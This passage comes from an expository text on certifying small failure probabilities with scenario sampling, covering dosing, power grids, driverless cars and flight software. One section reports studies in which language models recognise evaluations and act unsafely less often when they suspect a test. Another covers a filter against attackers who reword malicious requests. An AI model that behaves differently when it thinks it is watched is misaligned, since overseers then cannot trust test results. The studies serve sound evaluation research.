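The same work tested the effect of forecast errors with a target overload probability of 2.27%, which corresponds to a margin of two standard deviations for a Gaussian. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger than forecast, that margin equals only 1.6 true standard deviations and the overload probability rises to about 5.5%, consistent with the reported figure of less than 6%. A grid operator may be able to tolerate this error, because an overload is not necessarily catastrophic and operators can often correct it.

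### When the data are too few

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposes Seldonian algorithms, which may return a solution that breaks the user's behavioural constraints only with a probability below a chosen limit. When there is too little data to support any solution, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose a hospital wants to certify that a new dosing policy harms at most 1% of patients, with $\beta=5\%$. It needs 299 test cases without a failure. If it has only 100, the algorithm must return "No Solution Found", even if the policy is perfectly safe. The hospital could then accept a risk of 3%, which 100 cases without a failure can certify, or it could keep its existing treatment while it collects 199 more cases. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* recommends falling back on the existing solution where there is one. Patients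 then lose only the improvement that the new policy might have brought.

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also counts as Seldonian. The designer is supposed to discourage this by giving it a low score in the objective, so the safety guarantee alone doesn't make an algorithm useful. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, puts usefulness into the certificate itself. Along with the policy, it declares a minimum reward $\gamma$ and guarantees, with confidence $1-\beta$, that

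$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{the policy is unsafe or earns less than }\gamma\}\le\varepsilon .$$

A policy that does nothing might still obtain such a certificate, but a very low $\gamma$ would show the buyer that it is useless.

### Acting without accepting more risk

A larger $\varepsilon$ is hard to avoid when the outcome stays random until after the decision and no precaution can cover every case, as with gusts of wind. In many other situations, the designer can remove the cause of inaction.

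Data help most when the theories that block action make different predictions about cases that people can observe safely. In the three-theory example, one patient with a sensitivity below 1 rules out the power law, which gives such patients zero probability. If the true mean is 1, about 63% of patients have a sensitivity this low. Each further measurement typically reduces the odds of the mean-2 theory by a factor of about 1.2, so around 40 patients are enough to remove it even at $\alpha=0.00005$. A dose of 0.217 then meets the 1% limit, whereas without the data even a dose of 0.2 would need a limit of at least 8.2%. Gathering data is harder with the exploding machine because the most informative actions can also be dangerous.

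A plan can also adapt as $\delta$ becomes known. In the example of the rare disorder, a doctor could give each patient a test dose of 0.001, which is safe for everyone, and measure the response. Patients without the disorder could then receive at least 0.25, as under a chance constraint, while those with it stay at a dose they can tolerate. Adaptation is the better choice here, as long as there is a safe first step and the response appears before any harm.

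According to *Optimal Power Flow with Weighted Chance Constraints and General Policies* (2015), earlier chance-constrained models of power grids let generators respond to changes in the wind only by a fixed linear rule. This is unrealistic for large deviations and can make the plan more expensive than necessary. The paper allows other responses, such as activating reserves by hand when the wind is far from the forecast, so the operator doesn't have to pay for full protection in advance or accept more overloads.

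If a verified backup controller can bring the system to a safe state from wherever it is, the planner has to prove only that this will still be possible after the next action. This suits a robot that can always brake in time, but is of little use where no safe state is within reach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that can point to the safest option or refer a decision to people, which would give an AI more choices than acting or stopping. An unverified backup helps less. In the drone study by Badings and colleagues, such a controller could take over when the drone left the mapped area, but the certified probability stays the same because the certificate already counts leaving the area as failure.

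Shorter horizons leave more of the risk budget for each decision. Suppose a hospital allows a total risk of 10% that its dosing system harms anyone before the next review. If the system treats 25 patients in that time, the union bound allows a 0.4% risk for each, and under the exponential model with mean 1 the largest permitted dose is 0.181, below the effective dose of 0.2. With 14 patients or fewer, a dose of 0.2 is permitted. Shortening the horizon helps only if the review leads to a change, such as a better model or a decision to stop. Otherwise the hospital has just divided the same total risk into smaller periods. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues similarly distinguish the threshold for releasing one answer from the limit for a whole deployment, since the risks of many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total.

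A mentor can supply the experience that a cautious agent can't safely gather alone. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that considers only its most probable world models, taking just enough to cover, for example, 95% of its beliefs. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Because this discourages trying anything new, the agent sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. It always defers when its own worst-case value is zero, and otherwise is more likely to defer the more the mentor might gain. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's lists of possible worlds and possible mentors include the true ones, and the agent's calculations are intractable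 in general.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows what such an agent needs to stop asking its mentor for help. In general, an algorithm that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard learning algorithms can learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the rate of asking and the total risk added by the agent can both approach zero. For a medical system supervised by an experienced doctor, this could be a better way to avoid inaction than increasing $\varepsilon$. The theorem compares the agent with its mentor, though, so if the doctor's own prescriptions harm 1% of patients, the system may do the same.

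## Can samples certify very small probabilities?

In many of the examples where accepting a small risk made useful action possible again, that risk was 1% or more. This is too high for passenger flights, and an AI system that makes millions of decisions needs a much stricter limit for each one. Certifying a limit of one in a million or one in a billion takes far more samples.

### The rule of three

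For a single dose, or for a frozen policy that passes every test, the scenario approach requires $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is almost exactly $\varepsilon$, so

$$N\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore makes $N$ ten times larger.

| Risk level $\varepsilon$ | Samples at $\beta=5\%$ | Samples at $\beta$ = one in a million |
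|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 13.8 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 13.8 billion |

The number of patients in the last entry exceeds the world's population. With 50 decision variables instead of one, the simple formula for convex problems gives about 128 billion patients.

The column for $\beta=5\%$ leads to a rule of thumb that statisticians call the rule of three. Since $1-\varepsilon\le e^{-\varepsilon}$, a system with a failure probability of $3/N$ passes $N$ independent tests with probability

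$$\left(1-\frac{3}{N}\right)^N\le e^{-3}\approx 4.98\% .$$

After $N$ tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $3/N$. For a thousand tests, that bound is 0.3%. If one test fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/N$.

As a simple example of an empirical guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a driverless car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure, so the test gives only 63% confidence that the rate is below that level. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires about three million miles without a failure.

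### Software that almost never fails

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied this kind of arithmetic to flight control. Software doesn't wear out, so a program either meets its specification or doesn't. But its inputs vary unpredictably, so its failures occur at random and testers can treat them statistically.

Suppose the software may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. The average time to a failure is then ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years for a tester running one copy. Running 10,000 copies in parallel cuts the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

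They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how reliability improves as developers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive few inputs are an exception. Flight-control software typically receives at least ten inputs a second. If a program instead gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. An AI system that answers one question a day could therefore be much easier to certify than one that steers a car, provided someone can check its answers quickly enough.

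Redundancy seems to offer another way out. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each is wrong with probability $p=10^{-6}$ per run. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong is about

$$3p^2=3\times10^{-12}.$$

Testing can establish $p$, and squaring it gives the smaller probability. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the same calculation for a car with several kinds of sensor, and for a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs.

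Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test for independence at this level. Suppose each program fails once per 100,000 hours, and two fail together once per ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the tester might conclude that the programs are independent. The calculated failure rate would then be about $3\times10^{-10}$ per hour, but the true rate would be over 300 times higher. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than expected under independence. AI models that share training data could easily have the same blind spots, so the squared figure needs separate evidence.

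### Miles without a driver

A decade ago, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

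without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which began as a Google project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reported in September that its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Its published figures imply about three such crashes instead of 58. With three events, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury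 crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo's summary groups deaths with serious injuries, and even with no deaths, the mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national death rate is also a rough benchmark, because Waymo's comparison covers five urban areas and leaves out freeways.

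Kalra and Paddock were therefore largely right to expect that a few million miles would be enough to assess crashes and injuries, and that deaths would take far longer. They also wanted to know what developers could show before selling rides to the public, whereas much of Waymo's evidence comes from serving passengers.

### A small risk, many times over

Even a certified risk of one in a million may be too high for a system that people use constantly. At that risk, the probability of at least one failure over a million independent uses is about 63%, and a service with a billion uses a day would fail about a thousand times a day.

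Errors in a world model add up in the same way. In the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, safety over $n$ steps is guaranteed with probability $(1-\theta)^n$, where $\theta$ is the probability that the model is wrong at each step. To keep this above 99% for a million steps, $\theta$ must be no more than about one in 100 million.

The same reasoning shows how much testing a long deployment requires. To keep the total risk over $n$ uses below $r$, the risk per use must be about $r/n$, and certifying that takes

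$$N\approx\frac{n}{r}\ln\frac{1}{\beta}$$

tests. With $r=1\%$ and $\beta=5\%$, this is about 300 tests for every use the system will ever have. Lowering $\beta$ to one in a million raises it to almost 1,400. Testing on this scale is practical only if a test costs far less than a use, which usually means simulation.

### Making failures common

A simulator also lets the tester choose which cases to run. Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the true density of $\delta$ and the tester samples from a density $q$, then

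$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x,\delta)>0\}\,\frac{p(\delta)}{q(\delta)}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts in proportion to how likely it really is.

In the dosing example with exponential sensitivity and a mean of 1, a dose of 0.048 is unsafe for about one patient in a billion. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary draws. If the tester instead draws sensitivities from an exponential distribution with mean 20, about a third of the draws are failures, and roughly 2,800 draws give the same accuracy.

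However, calculating the weights requires knowing $p$, and the scenario approach was attractive because it avoided that requirement. If the true mean is 2, the dose harms about one patient in 32,000, but the calculation still gives one in a billion. Importance sampling removes most of the computation but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the tail. Choi and colleagues note that earlier attempts to combine it with scenario programs depended on special structure, such as independent yes-or-no unknowns, or on a suitable sampling distribution, which can be hard to find.

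Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. For a drone, the steps might be drifting one metre off course, then two metres, and so on until it hits a wall. Whenever a simulated flight reaches the next step, the tester copies its state and continues from there many times. If each of nine steps has a 10% chance of following the previous one, the failure probability is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. With 10,000 runs per step, 90,000 short runs can estimate this to within about 10% under ideal conditions. But splitting works well only if failures give some warning, so it helps little with a program that crashes on one input and works perfectly on all those near it.

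The remaining option is to extrapolate from common cases to rare ones. Suppose a hospital knows the sensitivity level that only 1% of patients exceed. The distributions compared earlier can all have the same 1% level, but the level that only one patient in a billion exceeds ranges from about twice as high to ten million times as high, depending on the distribution.

### Scaling the decision

Choi and colleagues build this kind of extrapolation into the scenario program. Their decision-scaled method draws ordinary samples but tightens every constraint by a factor $s\ge1$, which the decision-maker chooses. In general, the constraints become

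$$f(s^{-\gamma}x,\delta^{(i)})\le 0,\quad i=1,\dots,N,$$

where $\gamma$ describes how the decision must change as the uncertainty grows. In the dosing example $\gamma=-1$, because doubling a patient's sensitivity halves the safe dose. The constraint is then $s\,x\,\delta^{(i)}\le1$, so the dose must be safe for patients $s$ times as sensitive as those in the sample.

In return, the required sample falls to

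$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^{1/s^\alpha}}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the tail index, which is larger when extremes become rare faster. The sample size is therefore of order $\varepsilon^{-1/s^\alpha}$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, $\beta=1\%$ and one variable, the usual formula gives 11,211 samples. With $s=1.2$ and Gaussian tails, for which $\alpha=2$, it gives 1,359.

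The Weibull family shows why this works. If $\mathbb{P}\{\delta>t\}=\exp(-t^\alpha)$, then

$$\mathbb{P}\{\delta>st\}=\exp(-s^\alpha t^\alpha)=\big(\mathbb{P}\{\delta>t\}\big)^{s^\alpha}.$$

For an exponential distribution, $\alpha=1$. If a sample shows that at most 0.1% of patients exceed some sensitivity, then at most one in a million exceed twice that sensitivity, and at most one in a billion exceed three times that sensitivity. The next table uses the exact condition for a single dose, with $\beta=10^{-6}$.

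| Risk level | Scaling factor $s$ | Patients measured | Typical dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 13.8 million | 0.059 |
| One in a million | 2 | 13,809 | 0.051 |
| One in a billion | 1 | 13.8 billion | 0.042 |
| One in a billion | 3 | 13,809 | 0.034 |

This is a large saving for a modest loss of dose. The hospital doesn't need to know the mean, since the argument works for every exponential distribution, but it does need to assume the correct tail. If it assumes $\alpha=1$ when the true index is 1/2, the probability that the second row limits to one in a million could be 57 in a million. Under the power law it could be 500 in a million.

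### What the method assumes

Choi and colleagues' theorem requires the negative logarithm of the density to grow roughly like a power of the distance from the origin, with exponent $\alpha$. This covers Gaussian, exponential and Weibull distributions but excludes power laws. The method needs only $\alpha$, which Choi and colleagues say can be estimated reliably from data, and not a formula for how the unknowns depend on each other. But any such estimate uses observed extremes, and the certificate concerns events far beyond them.

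The constraint must also approach a fixed shape when the decision and the uncertainty grow or shrink together. In problems like dosing, where the decision shrinks as the uncertainty grows, doing nothing (the zero decision) must be safe in every case.

Most distributions match the Weibull formula only approximately, and the match improves further out in the tail. This is why the guarantee is asymptotic. With probability at least $1-\beta$, for any small $\eta>0$ the solution eventually satisfies

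$$V(x)\le\varepsilon^{1-\eta}$$

as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The theorem doesn't give the value of $\varepsilon$ at which this starts to hold. Choi and colleagues call the difference from $V(x)\le\varepsilon$ negligible in practice, but a violation probability that was always 100 times $\varepsilon$ would also satisfy the theorem, because the factor of 100 matters less and less on a logarithmic scale.

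For a standard Gaussian variable, 0.1% of values exceed 3.09. Multiplying this threshold by $\sqrt2$ should square the probability to one in a million, but about 6.2 values in a million exceed the resulting threshold of 4.37. A regulator who needs a limit for one particular $\varepsilon$ would have to bound this kind of error separately.

Choi and colleagues tested the scaled method on three problems: a portfolio of 20 assets, the cross-section of a load-bearing column, and a mathematical benchmark with three constraints that had to hold jointly. They used risk levels from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$ and repeated each test 100 times. The scaled method needed fewer samples and less computing time than the ordinary scenario approach, and its estimated violation probabilities stayed below the targets. Its solutions were slightly more cautious and had slightly worse objective values. In the third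 problem at $10^{-5}$, the scaled method found a solution in all 100 trials, while the ordinary approach found none.

These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, since the simulated data came from distributions with known tail indices. The simulations also used mild scaling, with $s^\alpha$ at 1.1 or 1.2. At 1.2, a single dose with a risk of one in a billion would still require about 437 million patients. Reducing that to 13,809 patients requires $s^\alpha=3$, where an error in the tail index matters much more.

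### Simulated cases, real cases and proof

A simulator that runs 1,000 cases a second can produce 13.8 billion in about 160 days, or in one day on 160 machines. It is therefore feasible to certify that a frozen policy's risk in the simulator is at most one in a billion, without assuming anything about the tail. Optimizing against that many cases is harder, because each one adds a constraint to the problem. The result applies only to the simulator, and a simulator error that affects one real case in 10,000 would far exceed a limit of one in a billion.

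Real cases don't have this weakness, but they are scarce. A hospital with 13,809 patient records can certify a risk of at most 0.1% at $\beta$ of one in a million. To certify a much smaller risk, it needs either more patients or an assumption about those it hasn't seen. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise describes the levels of software reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

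Proof avoids the problem of sample size because it can cover every admitted input at once. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical computer systems demand formal mathematical methods for this kind of reason. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't show which development method produces the most reliable software at these levels of reliability, so the case for proof also has to rest on reasoning.

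Proof and testing together justify more confidence than either does alone. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock considered only the miles a car had driven. Nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to trust it, and how much confidence safe driving can justify depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

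Suppose that after a proof and a careful review, an assessor is 99.9% sure that a program will never fail in use. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, it fails with some unknown probability $q$ each time. The probability that such a program passes $N$ independent tests and then fails on the next use is $q(1-q)^N$, which is never more than $1/(eN)$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{next use fails}\mid N\text{ passes}\}\le\frac{0.001}{0.999}\cdot\frac{1}{eN}\approx\frac{0.00037}{N}.$$

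If the assessor is 99.9% sure beforehand that the program is correct, a million clean tests bring the bound on its failure probability below four in ten billion. Without that prior confidence, the rule of three supports a limit of only three in a million. If the assessor is just 90% sure, the bound is about four in 100 million, so even a fallible proof helps a great deal. The 99.9% is hard to justify, since even a fully verified program can be wrong, as the key-derivation procedure mentioned earlier was.

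## Does the bound hold once the system is deployed?

Even with plenty of samples, a scenario certificate covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the samples. For example, a hospital takes its sample before it deploys a dosing system, but the patients or their habits may change afterward, sometimes because of the system.

### Samples that resemble each other

The scenario theorem requires independent samples. Suppose a hospital measures 1,375 patients from 275 families of five, and everyone in a family has the same sensitivity. The hospital then has only 275 independent samples. The probability that none of the patients is among the most sensitive 1% of the population rises from one in a million to $0.99^{275}$, or about 6.3%.

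The usual remedy is to treat each related group as a single scenario. In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025) plan how to store energy in the batteries of parked electric cars. Departures within a day may be related, so each scenario covers a whole day, and independence has to hold only between days. They consider this reasonable because departures on one day are barely correlated with those on the same weekday in later weeks. A long transport strike would break the assumption.

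### When conditions drift

Suppose sensitivity is exponential with mean 1 when the hospital takes its sample, and the mean later rises to 2 because many patients start taking another drug. The typical scenario dose of 0.13 then harms about 2% of patients, twice the certified limit. If the mean rose only to 1.5, the dose would harm about 0.6%, still within the limit, because the dose was more cautious than necessary. The hospital can't count on this margin, since it varies from sample to sample.

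In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) measured a much larger failure on simulated power grids. Grid operators need to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. Simulating every outage in full takes too long, so they use a quick estimate to choose which ones to skip. Manoharan used past data to set the threshold for skipping so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. When the load on the grid grew, the actual share reached 50% to 86% on two of the three grids and stayed within the limit on the third.

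The bound can still hold after smaller changes. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tests robot policies that decline to act when the risk looks too high, with a 5% limit on violations. The median violation rate stayed between 3.8% and 4.4% under three changes in the tasks or settings. It exceeded the limit when the noise went outside the range used for calibration, reaching 8.7% at a noise level of 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper suggests calibrating over a slightly wider range than the robot is likely to meet, which is much like widening an uncertainty set.

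### Decisions that change the distribution

A decision can itself cause the shift. In another of Manoharan's tests, a new controller minimized generation cost without considering outages. The share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30% to 61%, and a threshold calibrated under the old controller no longer met its 15% limit.

People react to decisions too. Suppose patients who feel better start drinking alcohol again, which makes them more sensitive to the drug, so that a dose $x$ leads to a mean sensitivity of $1+5x$. If the system uses the original mean of 1, it prescribes 0.217 for a risk of 1%. The mean then rises to about 2.1, and the dose harms 11% of patients. If the system measures the new sensitivities and recalculates, it prescribes 0.104. Patients then drink less, and further recalculations give doses of 0.143 and 0.127. The dose eventually settles at 0.131, which has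 a risk of exactly 1% under the behaviour it causes.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, call such a decision a performative solution. If $\mathbb{P}_x$ is the distribution that decision $x$ brings about, a performative solution $x^*$ satisfies

$$x^*\in\arg\min_y\ c(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{x^*}\{f(y,\delta)>0\}\le\varepsilon .$$

Once people have reacted to $x^*$, the decision-maker has no reason to change it. Another decision might still be better overall, because this definition holds people's reaction to $x^*$ fixed when comparing the alternatives.

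Zhu and Han look for this fixed point by repeatedly deploying a decision, sampling the resulting distribution and solving a new scenario program. They prove that the process converges if any change in one decision causes a change in the next that is smaller by at least a fixed factor, and if the number of scenarios grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The first condition matters because if the mean sensitivity were $1+400x^2$, the dose would end up alternating between about 0.205 and 0.012. The higher dose would harm 76% of patients each time it was used. The scenario guarantee wouldn't prevent this, because in each round it covers only the distribution that the previous dose produced.

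The proofs also have gaps. Zhu and Han use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a performative solution exists. The theorem requires the set of best decisions to be convex, which they don't show and which often fails under chance constraints. Their later results avoid this problem by assuming there is only one best decision. The convergence proof assumes that the scenario solution approaches the chance-constrained one as the number of scenarios grows, but when every scenario is imposed, it approaches the worst-case solution instead. In the alcohol example, the dose would slowly fall towards zero rather than settle at 0.131. Discarding a suitable share of the scenarios might solve this, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

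The experiment simulates a filter that blocks malicious requests to a language model while attackers reword their requests in response. The filter and the distribution of requests stabilize, but Zhu and Han report no violation rates. As printed, their formula for the attackers' response moves malicious requests further into the region the filter blocks. Real attackers would do the opposite, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method protects against them.

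Reactions can also take time. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies distributions that keep changing after each decision. In such cases, samples taken soon after a decision come from a temporary distribution. For example, the hospital might measure its patients before their drinking habits have settled.

### Adversaries with limited reach

A bound on the violation probability does not protect against an adversary who can pick any case, but scenario theory can provide a guarantee against an adversary who can change the distribution only by a limited amount.

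Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, assume that the new distribution lies within a known Wasserstein distance $\mu$ of the sampled one. They pick a radius $R$ and count the sampled cases that are at or beyond the safety limit, or that would cross it if they moved by up to $R$. Call this count $s$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the violation probability under the new distribution satisfies

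$$V'(x)\le\overline{\varepsilon}(s)+\frac{\mu}{R},$$

where $\overline{\varepsilon}(s)$ is the same upper limit on risk as in the complexity interval.

The second term comes from Markov's inequality. If cases move by $\mu$ on average, at most a share $\mu/R$ of them can move further than $R$. The first term covers the cases that move by $R$ or less. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the new distribution after seeing the decision. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) adds a similar term to bounds on where a moving system can end up.

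In the dosing example with $\mu=0.01$, the hospital could measure 2,757 patients, which limits the first part of the risk to 0.5% with $\beta$ at one in a million. It could then choose a dose safe for someone 2 units more sensitive than anyone in the sample, which limits the second part to $0.01/2=0.5\%$ and the total to 1%. The typical dose is then about 0.097. With no shift, measuring 1,375 patients gives the same 1% limit and a typical dose of 0.13.

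With $\mu=0.1$, the margin would have to be 20 units, and the dose would fall to about 0.035. This is very cautious if every patient becomes 0.1 units more sensitive, since the risk of any given dose would rise by only about a tenth. The margin is so large because the bound also covers a shift concentrated in the few patients closest to danger.

Campi and colleagues tested the bound on 500 random points in a disk. The decision was the smallest convex region containing all the points, and a violation was a new point outside it. For $\mu=0.001$, they certified a risk of at most 20.9%. They then acted as the adversary and moved probability from just inside the region's edge to just outside. The actual risk was 11.8%, so the bound was less than twice a risk that an adversary could cause. The user still has to know $\mu$ and can't estimate it from samples of the old distribution.

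### Errors that an optimizer finds

An optimizer can choose an unsafe policy even if the simulator is accurate in most cases. Suppose one in 1,000 possible policies is safe, one in 100 exploits a bug that hides its failures, and the tests catch all the others. Then about ten of every eleven policies that pass exploit the bug. Running more simulated cases doesn't help, because they all have the same bug.

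Manoharan's power grids show the same effect. One common screening rule skips every outage that the fast estimate predicts is safe, so it never catches the outages wrongly predicted to be safe. On the largest grid, 33.5% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload. Adding a 10% safety margin made no difference. In one group of outages that all caused overloads under heavy load, the estimate predicted no overload for 97%, so these errors were far larger than the margin.

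### Tuning on the same scenarios

A developer who keeps adjusting a policy and testing it on the same cases can make the result meaningless. Suppose a policy harms 5% of patients, or about 69 in 1,375 tests. If the developer adds a special rule for each of those 69 patients, the policy passes every test. The formula for a frozen policy then seems to certify a risk of at most 1%, but the risk for new patients is still about 5%.

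The union bound can account for reusing test data if the developer lists all the candidates before looking at the data. With 1,000 candidate policies, each test needs a $\beta$ 1,000 times smaller, which raises the number of cases from 1,375 to 2,062. Campi and colleagues use the same correction when they try 30 values of $R$ on one sample. If the developer makes 20 yes-or-no choices after seeing test results, there are about a million possible final policies, and 2,754 cases are enough. But few developers can list every policy that months of tuning might have produced.

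Drawing fresh cases for each redesign avoids the need for a list. At 1,375 cases each, ten redesigns would take 13,750 cases, and the probability of any false certificate would be at most $10\beta$. The fresh cases must also reflect current conditions. Berger and Jungers draw fresh cases every time their planner repeats its task, but their proof assumes that conditions stay fixed, and they cover slow changes only in experiments.

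### Models that recognize a test

A capable AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models whether conversations came from tests or real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models. These scores measure whether models can recognize tests when asked, not whether they would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

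*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave vision-language models ordinary instructions that would cause harm because of a hazard in the scene. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of episodes, compared with 39% otherwise. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the models safer, because they both suspected a test more often and were unsafe less often when they gave a single answer than when they controlled a robot step by step.

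The same experiment shows that a test can mislead even when the model doesn't recognize it as a test. Across six models, the share of unsafe actions was 14% when Alt asked in a chat what a robot should do, and 47% when the models controlled a simulated robot arm. The three open-weight models caused the increase, while the three closed ones showed no measurable change. A certificate based on the chats would therefore have greatly understated the risk of using some of these models to control robots.

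Suppose a model recognizes a share $r$ of tests and always behaves safely in those. If it fails with probability $q$ when it suspects nothing, its failure rate in the tests is

$$(1-r)\,q .$$

With $r=80\%$, a certified test risk of 1% allows a risk of 5% in real use. If the model recognizes every test, the tests give no information about $q$, however many are run. $r$ is also hard to measure, because a model can recognize a test without revealing it.

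*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that developers must restrict their safety claims once they know that a model's behaviour depends on the test setting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmarks measure. Developers can also make tests more like real use. Alt, for example, placed one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one, because models given a hazardous task first had often suspected a test.

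### Reweighting the old sample

If the shift is known, the decision-maker can give more weight to cases that have become more common. Suppose a policy harms 4% of older patients and 0.5% of younger ones. In a hospital where 10% of patients are older, the total risk is 0.85%. In one where 40% are older, it is 1.9%. The second hospital can calculate its total risk from the first hospital's data if the risk within each age group is the same at both.

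*Available Guardrails* (2026) tests this on systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the share of requests that a system wasn't built to handle rose to 30%, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Exact reweighting restored the accuracy of its answers to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

Reweighting can't help when the same inputs start to have different correct outcomes, because the change doesn't show in the inputs. Newly labelled data can help. For a shift of this kind with a severity of 5%, recalibrating on fresh labels brought accuracy back to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. At 10%, the result was another do-nothing solution, in which the system stopped answering requests altogether.

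### Fresh audits

Manoharan's remedy is to recalibrate every time the state of the grid changes. The operator simulates a random sample of outages in full, then uses the results to choose which of the others to skip. With the cost-minimizing controller, 4.3% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload, well within the 15% limit. But the operator had to simulate 84% of all outages, so the method saved little work. With a 1% limit, the operator had to simulate every outage on the two smaller grids.

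This works however the grid's conditions shift, because the sample comes from the present. But the full simulation must be correct and must finish before the operator acts. A hospital cannot do the same if the only way to check a dose is to give it to someone.

### Long-run rates

Online conformal methods adjust a safety margin after every outcome. In the dosing system that adds a margin $R$ to each patient's predicted sensitivity, let $h_t$ be 1 if patient $t$ comes to harm and 0 otherwise. The system then updates the margin by

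$$R_{t+1}=R_t+\eta\,(h_t-\varepsilon),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\eta=1$, the margin rises by 0.99 after each harmed patient and falls by 0.01 after each unharmed one. Adding up the updates for $T$ patients gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T h_t=\varepsilon+\frac{R_{T+1}-R_1}{\eta T}.$$

If the margin never moves by more than 10, the system harms at most 2% of the first 1,000 patients and at most 1.1% of the first 10,000. This bound requires no assumption about the distribution and holds even if an adversary chooses the patients, but it does require that some margin be large enough to prevent harm. In Manoharan's tests, a threshold adjusted in this way still left a violation rate of about 50% on the largest grid, because the quick estimate gave dangerous outages the same scores as safe ones.

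The guarantee also covers only the average rate of harm. The ten patients harmed among the first 1,000 could come in a row at the start of an epidemic. Because the margin keeps shrinking until someone is harmed, the system eventually harms about 1% of patients even where a safer policy would work almost as well. This may be acceptable for minor side effects, but not for deaths.

### Checking the world model at run time

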